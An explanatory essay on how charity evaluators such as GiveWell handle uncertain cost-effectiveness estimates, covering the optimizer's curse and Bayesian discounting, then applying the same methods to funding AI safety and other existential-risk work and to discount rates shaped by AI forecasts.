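The blogger titotal (2026) simulated this choice ten thousand times in *The best cause will disappoint you*, with 15 well-studied and 15 speculative programmes. True effects varied equally in both groups, but the speculative estimates had four times the error. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Funding the well-studied programme with the highest estimate instead saved nearly twice as many lives. After a Bayesian adjustment, the simulated funder chose a well-studied programme 90% of the time and was correct in about three quarters of runs.

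These results assume that speculative programmes are no better on average and that their true effects vary no more. The discount depends on the ratio of the error to the spread of true effects. If the speculative programmes' true effects also varied four times as much, their estimates would need no extra discount. Someone who thinks a few untested ideas are enormously valuable can therefore accept the mathematics and still prefer speculative programmes.

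### Haber's remedy and GiveWell's answer

GiveWell ranks programmes by its best guess of their cost-effectiveness. *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (Haber, 2022), which won a $20,000 prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its own work, argued that this makes GiveWell favour uncertain programmes and, overall, weaker ones. Haber proposed a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model thousands of times with each input drawn at random from its plausible range. GiveWell would then rank programmes by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile, which 80% of the runs exceed.

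A commenter replied that Haber's demonstration assumed normally distributed cost-effectiveness, which puts programmes close together. The 99th percentile was only 1 unit above the 95th under that assumption, but 10 units above it under a fairly conservative log-normal one, a gap too wide for ordinary measurement error to reverse often. Haber answered that the normal distribution was only meant to keep the demonstration simple, and that a low percentile depends little on the upper tail anyway. The commenter's point is also weaker if errors multiply, as they do in a model that is mostly multiplication.

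In its 2023 document on uncertainty, GiveWell acknowledged the problem but rejected the proposed correction because it already discounts doubtful inputs. A follow-up to a trial in Kenyan schools found that childhood deworming raised adult income by 10%. GiveWell multiplies this by 0.13, leaving 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and the effects on schooling were too small to explain the income gain. It multiplies the effect of vitamin A on child deaths by 0.74 because many of the trials date from the 1980s and 1990s and the biology is unclear. It uses the trial results for preventive malaria medicine largely unadjusted.

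GiveWell argues that a low percentile on top of these discounts would penalise the same doubt twice. The two programmes in the earlier example show what would happen:

| | Speculative | Well studied |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 20 | 10 |
| 20th percentile of the raw estimate | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Adjusted estimate | 6.5 | 9 |
| 20th percentile after adjustment | 2.5 | 7.1 |

Haber's rule ranks the programmes correctly, but only narrowly, when it is applied to raw estimates. When it is applied to adjusted estimates, it makes the well-studied programme look nearly three times as good, although the best guess is about 1.4 times. GiveWell could instead remove its discounts and adjust the final figure once. It prefers to adjust the inputs because its staff can better judge how much deworming could plausibly affect a person's income than what multiple of the benchmark a deworming programme should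 score.

This defence holds only if GiveWell discounts every noisy input, and GiveWell found cases where it hadn't. It had estimated mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide on nets by averaging laboratory tests within each country, although results within one country often ranged from 0% to 100%. As a result, it cut its estimate of the nets' effect by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. That difference alone made nets look about twice as effective in Nigeria, and GiveWell thinks it may have steered money away from Chad. GiveWell's method also implied that rotavirus causes 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. GiveWell called the Indian figure implausible and pointed to a trial in which the vaccine prevented about half of severe rotavirus cases. The trial is weak support because it measured how well the vaccine works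 against rotavirus, not how many deaths rotavirus causes.

GiveWell also can't check most of its discounts, because it never observes the true effect. The 0.13 for deworming could be too harsh or too generous. Titotal suspects that GiveWell still judges each programme in isolation, which would give the more uncertain of two equally scrutinised programmes an unfair advantage. If the discounts were right, that advantage would disappear, because an estimate that already includes the proper adjustment isn't biased by being the highest. The dispute is therefore about whether GiveWell discounts its weakest evidence enough, and nobody has the data to settle it.

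In 2023 GiveWell agreed to show its uncertainty by publishing 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs and, for its top charities, a simulated range for the final figure. By mid-2024 it had published checks that varied one input at a time but not the full ranges, which GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen acknowledged were overdue. At least some later work, such as the 2025 lookback on pneumonia treatment in Tanzania, includes a range for the result. GiveWell intends these ranges to remind readers and its own staff how rough the estimates are, but it still ranks programmes by its best guess.

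### Whether anyone can supply the prior

Chris Smith worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years and ran its main cost-effectiveness models for most of that time. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argues that Bayesian adjustment suits an organisation with long records of forecasts and measured results, and that effective altruists rarely have either. He takes the phrase "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something nobody has, in this case a well-grounded prior.

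Smith tried to estimate the probability of whole-brain emulation, which means copying a mind into a computer, within his lifetime. His guess went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before he compromised on 1 in 1,000. He thinks numbers like this are too hazy to use in the same formulas as the odds of a coin toss. He also objects to Karnofsky's argument that a person whose intuition really amounts to a prior could draw that prior and do the calculation. If they can't draw it, adjusting by intuition may be sensible, but it isn't Bayesian.

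When Smith shared *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic replied that anyone can specify a prior, and that Bayesian theory already distinguishes hazy probabilities from solid ones because new evidence shifts the hazy ones more. The critic also pointed out that the optimizer's curse affects other ways of choosing. Funders who accept everything above a threshold, as GiveWell does with its funding bar, or who count how many different models favour a programme, also tend to favour programmes that chance errors make look better than they are.

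The critic is right that analysts can't avoid the problem by doing without a prior. Ranking programmes by their raw estimates gives the same order as assuming a prior with unlimited spread, and hardly anyone believes that a typical charity could have any value at all. But Barry's figures of $4,500 and $260 support Smith on precision, because they show that two reasonable people can choose priors that differ by a factor of 17. A rough prior can show that a speculative estimate needs a large cut, but not how large.

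Smith's main practical example is deworming in places where most infections are light. GiveWell estimates the benefits there by extrapolating from a study of children with much heavier infections and other kinds of worm. Smith doesn't believe anyone can do this reliably, however many discounts they apply, and suggests that a funder might survey experts instead. GiveWell's staff replied in 2019 that the optimizer's curse seemed a real threat but that they had found no promising way to adjust for it. They had instead consulted sceptics of deworming and paid for research that might prove them wrong.

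### Cluster thinking

Neither discounting inputs nor running a simulation can correct a model that leaves out something important, because both adjust only the inputs the model already has. GiveWell responds to this kind of error with what Karnofsky calls cluster thinking. A person using it looks at a decision from several separate perspectives and limits the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain, however extreme its conclusion. In sequence thinking, by contrast, a person makes a best guess at each step of one argument and accepts whatever follows.

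GiveWell asks whether trusted experts support a programme, whether the reasons to expect it to work make intuitive sense, and whether the charity has a good record. While preparing its reply to Haber, it spoke to decision-makers at three investment firms and a global health organisation, none of whom would rely entirely on a quantitative model.

Karnofsky tried to state the idea formally in 2014. Each perspective produces an estimate, which in the simplest case is weighted by the inverse of its variance, as in Amodei's formula. Suppose the spreadsheet estimate of a grant's value is 100 with an uncertainty of 50, while the estimates from the charity's track record and from expert opinion are 5 and 8, each with an uncertainty of 5. The combined estimate is about 7. If the spreadsheet estimate were 1,000 with an uncertainty of 500, the result would be about 6.5. As with the mugging, this protection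 disappears if the uncertainty doesn't grow with the claim. An estimate of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 50 would give about 11. The simple formula also assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent, which is false when the experts formed their views from the same trial that the spreadsheet uses.

Karnofsky supports cluster thinking by pointing to successful forecasters, who combine many models and don't let one dominate. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* objected in 2026 that this evidence concerns predictions, not decisions. A funder who averages several forecasts and then maximises expected value is not protected from extreme claims. If one of three models predicts 10⁵⁰ lives saved, the average is still about 3 × 10⁴⁹. The success of pooled forecasts doesn't justify the further step of limiting that model's influence on the decision.

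A reader of Karnofsky's 2011 post cited evidence against relying on overall impressions. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had found that even crude formulas often predict better than experts' overall judgement, partly because a formula treats every case alike. Karnofsky replied that those formulas are quite different from an expected-value calculation, which often uses guesses as inputs. GiveWell acknowledged the problem of consistency in 2023, saying it had no settled view of how much weight to give its outside perspectives or how to apply them in the same way to every programme.

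## Applying the method to AI safety and other existential risks

Some effective altruists use the same method for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual calculation is short:

good done per dollar = value at stake × absolute reduction in risk ÷ cost

Each project reduces the risk of extinction only slightly, so funders measure the reduction in basis points. A project that lowers the risk from 5% to 4.99% reduces it by one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point.

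Extinction would kill about 8 billion people alive today, so one basis point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 each, saving 800,000 people costs $4 billion. A funder who cares only about people alive now should prefer global health whenever reducing extinction risk by one basis point costs more than about $4 billion. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower that threshold, since GiveWell's charities mostly save young children.

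Counting future people raises the number of lives at stake, by an amount that depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem 2026) assumes a 2% chance per generation of extinction from other causes and estimates about 90 billion people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a scenario in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years.

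| Who counts | People at stake | Price at which a basis point matches global health |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | $4 billion |
| Hazem's estimate with future generations | 90 billion | $45 billion |
| Bostrom's scenario | 10¹⁶ | $5,000 trillion |

The last price is about fifty years of the world's output. If it were right, almost any project with a real chance of working would be worth funding.

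### Thorstad's criticism

Bostrom concluded from his scenario that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this treats a risk that recurs every century as if humanity faced it only once. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, humanity must keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who argue as Bostrom does put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, and nobody alive today can do much about the risk in the thousandth century.

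Thorstad also objects that such calculations ignore all the other things that could kill everyone. If the total risk stays at 20% a century, humanity's expected future is about four centuries. He applied this to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%. With a biological risk of 2% a century and a future of a million years, the programme buys a year of life for 12.5 cents. A total risk of 20% a century raises the cost to $50, or to $250 if the programme works only in this century. Thorstad puts GiveWell's best programmes at about $100 per life-year. With the lowest biological risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered, the biosecurity programme's cost reaches $3.1 million per life-year.

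His third objection is that the large numbers assume people will fill whatever room they have, although birth rates fall as countries grow richer.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that humanity might reach a state where extinction is practically impossible, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. If there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible and a 10% chance that humanity survives until then, the value of preventing extinction falls only a hundredfold, which hardly matters if 10⁵² future people are at stake. A commenter answered that this makes the case for reducing risk depend on a further premise, that a dangerous technology will also abolish every other danger, which many funders won't accept. In the blogger's argument, as in Pascal's Mugging, a small probability of enormous value also determines the conclusion.

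Thorstad's corrections don't change the estimate of 800,000 expected deaths among people alive now. Even four centuries with a population of 10 billion would contain 4 trillion years of life, more than ten times what the present population has left. He mainly refutes the claim that the stakes are so large that cost hardly matters.

### What a basis point costs

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) collects several prices and adds his own. He wrote it for the charity-research group SoGive some years before publishing it, so its inputs are old.

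For AI safety research, which aims to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, Sempere divides the field's total cost by its total effect. He guesses that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in the field for 3 to 7 years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and have cut existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. For example, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $1 billion. If they cut the risk by 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points), each basis point would cost $50 million. His full range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

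| Estimate | Price per basis point | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, a price to accept eagerly | about $5.4 million | All the money available for existential risk ($3–15 billion) divided by all the risk (7–30%) |
| Sempere, AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | The field's cost divided by its guessed effect |
| Linch Zhang, on the Effective Altruism Forum | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about the available grants |
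| Sempere, a price never to exceed | about $3 billion | 10–100 million people working for 5–50 years to remove a 100% risk |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | $200 trillion for saving the world |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Open Philanthropy's figure is what a basis point is worth compared with global health. Sempere argues that a funder choosing between existential-risk projects should instead ask how cheaply anyone can buy one. He once valued good headphones at $6,000 or more, but he had no reason to pay that when excellent ones cost under $500. If one project offers a basis point for $50 million, a funder who pays $20 billion for one elsewhere gives up 400 basis points. A health service should likewise compare a new drug with the care it displaces.

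The estimated cost also depends on how the analyst averages. Suppose a $10 million project is equally likely to remove one basis point of risk or a thousandth of one. The cost per basis point is then either $10 million or $10 billion, which averages about $5 billion. But the project removes about half a basis point on average, which implies a cost of about $20 million per basis point. In Sempere's model of AI safety research, the mean cost per basis point is $94 billion, while the mean reduction per dollar implies about $7 million. The second figure is the relevant one for a funder who maximises expected value, and it depends heavily on the most optimistic guesses.

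### Government spending and Jones's model

Governments pay far more than $5,000 to save a citizen's life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, reducing extinction risk by one basis point, which would prevent 34,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, is worth $340 billion to the United States alone. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending without giving any weight to future generations.

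In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a purely selfish society should spend on reducing this risk. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which would strike in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for those ten years. He then ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%.

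The baseline result seems inconsistent with its inputs. Spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life, but a year's consumption is $56,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, return only about 60 cents each. The January 2025 draft appears to compare the value of life with one year's consumption but spending with ten years' income. In matching units, the baseline case justifies no spending, and fewer of the random runs would justify spending 1%.

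Even with that repaired, the model couldn't show that any particular project works. Jones assumes how well spending reduces risk, drawing values between 0 and 99% for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. He doesn't base these values on anything safety researchers have done, and in his model extra money never makes the risk worse. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, he says the result depends on "the effectiveness of such investment".

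### Inputs that nobody can measure

GiveWell can estimate the effect of malaria nets from trials and later check some of its forecasts. Evaluators of AI safety cannot run trials to measure existential risk, so they measure intermediate outputs, such as papers written or researchers trained. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, modelled the output of its field-building programmes in quality-adjusted research years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) cites MATS, a training programme that admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Applicants selected this carefully might have entered the field anyway. Sempere suggests comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, which would show how many researchers a programme adds but not how much they reduce the risk.

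Forecasts of the risk itself also differ. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. A later survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of about 9% for similar outcomes. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% in 2022, and in May 2026 one of its members expected its current forecasts to be about the same. These groups didn't all answer the same question, but the highest figure is 66 times the lowest. If safety work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, its estimated benefit varies by the same factor.

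In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that a new graduate who goes into AI safety research does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. His calculation used a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, which he attributed to Samotsvety. Almost six weeks later, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's figure was 25% and that a January 2026 forecast Hazem had also cited didn't exist. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and couldn't say where the 0.75% came from. Since the result is roughly proportional to the risk, using 25% would raise it to about $170 million a year. As with the $3.41 for deworming, few readers can tell which answer is plausible.

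His other crucial input was that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. The figure came from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum suggesting 5% to 10%, and Hazem says nobody has measured it. Sempere had no firmer basis for his upper limit of 2% on the whole field's effect. He was sure the true figure was below 5% and judged 2% reasonable. Hazem argues that even sceptical inputs leave a large benefit, so a critic must be pessimistic about several of them at once. That is a fair point about the size of the benefit, but it assumes that safety work helps.

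### Work that may do harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI risk, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is making one's effect positive. He thinks even worthless research does harm, because it takes attention from better work, and that exaggerated results give false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Sempere adds that people from the community worried about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

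Hazem suggested a simple way to include the possibility that safety work increases the risk. Suppose the work has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% per doubling of effort and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%. If the chance that the work helps falls to 70%, the expected cut is 4%, and at 55% it is 1%. Below 50%, more effort would be expected to raise the risk. Doubt about the direction of the effect can therefore matter more than doubt about its size.

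Sempere suggests that funders could fund only work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as research into how AI models work internally, or accept some chance of harm as part of the expected value. They could also argue that AI already attracts so much attention that safety work adds little to it. This argument addresses the worry about publicity better than it addresses Dickens's concern about research that makes AI products more useful. Dickens would want anyone entering the field to explain first why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. He thinks this matters more than adjusting the inputs of a cost-effectiveness model.

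### Hits-based giving and worldview diversification

Funders can also stop trying to rank everything on one scale. In hits-based giving, a funder makes many risky grants, expects most of them to fail and hopes that a few large successes will make up for the failures. If a funder makes twenty grants of $5 million and only one succeeds, lowering existential risk by five basis points, the price is still $20 million per basis point. Coefficient Giving uses the term for its policy and research grants in global health, which it considers riskier than GiveWell's. The approach works best where a funder can recognise successes, such as a new vaccine or a changed law. If a grant prevents extinction, nobody sees the success, so a funder can't learn from past grants which kinds to repeat.

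Worldview diversification means splitting money between moral outlooks and looking for the best grants within each. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 1% chance that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people count morally. Averaging across outlooks still gives an expected 10¹⁴ lives at stake, so all the money would go to protecting future people. Setting aside a fixed share for global health prevents this, and the funder can still compare programmes within that share in one unit. Coefficient Giving's threshold for global health grants is now $100 per year of healthy life.

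A funder who diversifies by splitting its money has no calculation to determine how large each share should be, and will pass over grants that a single expected-value ranking would favour. Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how much diversification adds. Alexander Berger considers its support for GiveWell a modestly valuable form of diversification, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of funding bars already captures the benefit.

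### AI forecasts and GiveWell's discount rate

Expectations about AI can also change estimates for ordinary health programmes. GiveWell discounts future income gains by 4% a year. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) splits this rate into 1.7% because gains matter less as people grow richer, 0.9% for benefits, such as lower stress, that build up over time, and 1.4% for the chance that an upheaval prevents the gains.

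Oscar Delaney (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued that 1.4% is too low for anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon. He cited a forecast that gave even odds of this by 2040, which implies a chance of about 3.8% a year. Allowing for other upheavals, he suggested a total discount rate of 7%, which cuts the estimate for deworming by about 45%. The estimate for deworming falls most because treated children earn more only as adults. An income gain twenty years away is worth 46% of its face value at a 4% discount rate and 26% at 7%.

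The change could alter GiveWell's ranking. Deworming in Kenya would fall from 35 times the benchmark to about 19. Nets in Guinea would fall from 23 times to about 19 as well, if 38% of their value comes from later income, as in the Uganda model, and that part also shrinks by 45%.

Commenters replied that AI might take years to reach the poorest countries, and that saving a life could be worth more if AI makes later life longer or better. Delaney accepted that these points weakened his conclusion. The argument is weaker still for deaths averted, which GiveWell's 2020 note doesn't discount. Hazem nevertheless cut a GiveWell donation to 74% of its original value, mostly because advanced AI might have saved the same children anyway. But a technology that arrives in 2033 can't save a child who would die of malaria next year.

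GiveWell commissioned a review of its discount rate in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommended 4.3%, because of faster expected economic growth. It kept the 1.4% component, with low confidence, because that was roughly in line with other organisations' figures. SoGive proposed 4.8%, partly to account for catastrophic risks. That rate would cut deworming's estimated cost-effectiveness by about 15%. GiveWell has said that even a 10% rate probably wouldn't change its list of top charities, which doesn't include deworming.

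Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues' *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (January 2026), an assessment of the review, still gives the rate as 4%. One of its criticisms is that GiveWell's 4% is equivalent to more than 7% at organisations that discount gains in dollars. GiveWell discounts percentage gains, and a fixed sum becomes a smaller percentage of income as people grow richer. Delaney's 7% would therefore be about 10% in dollar terms.
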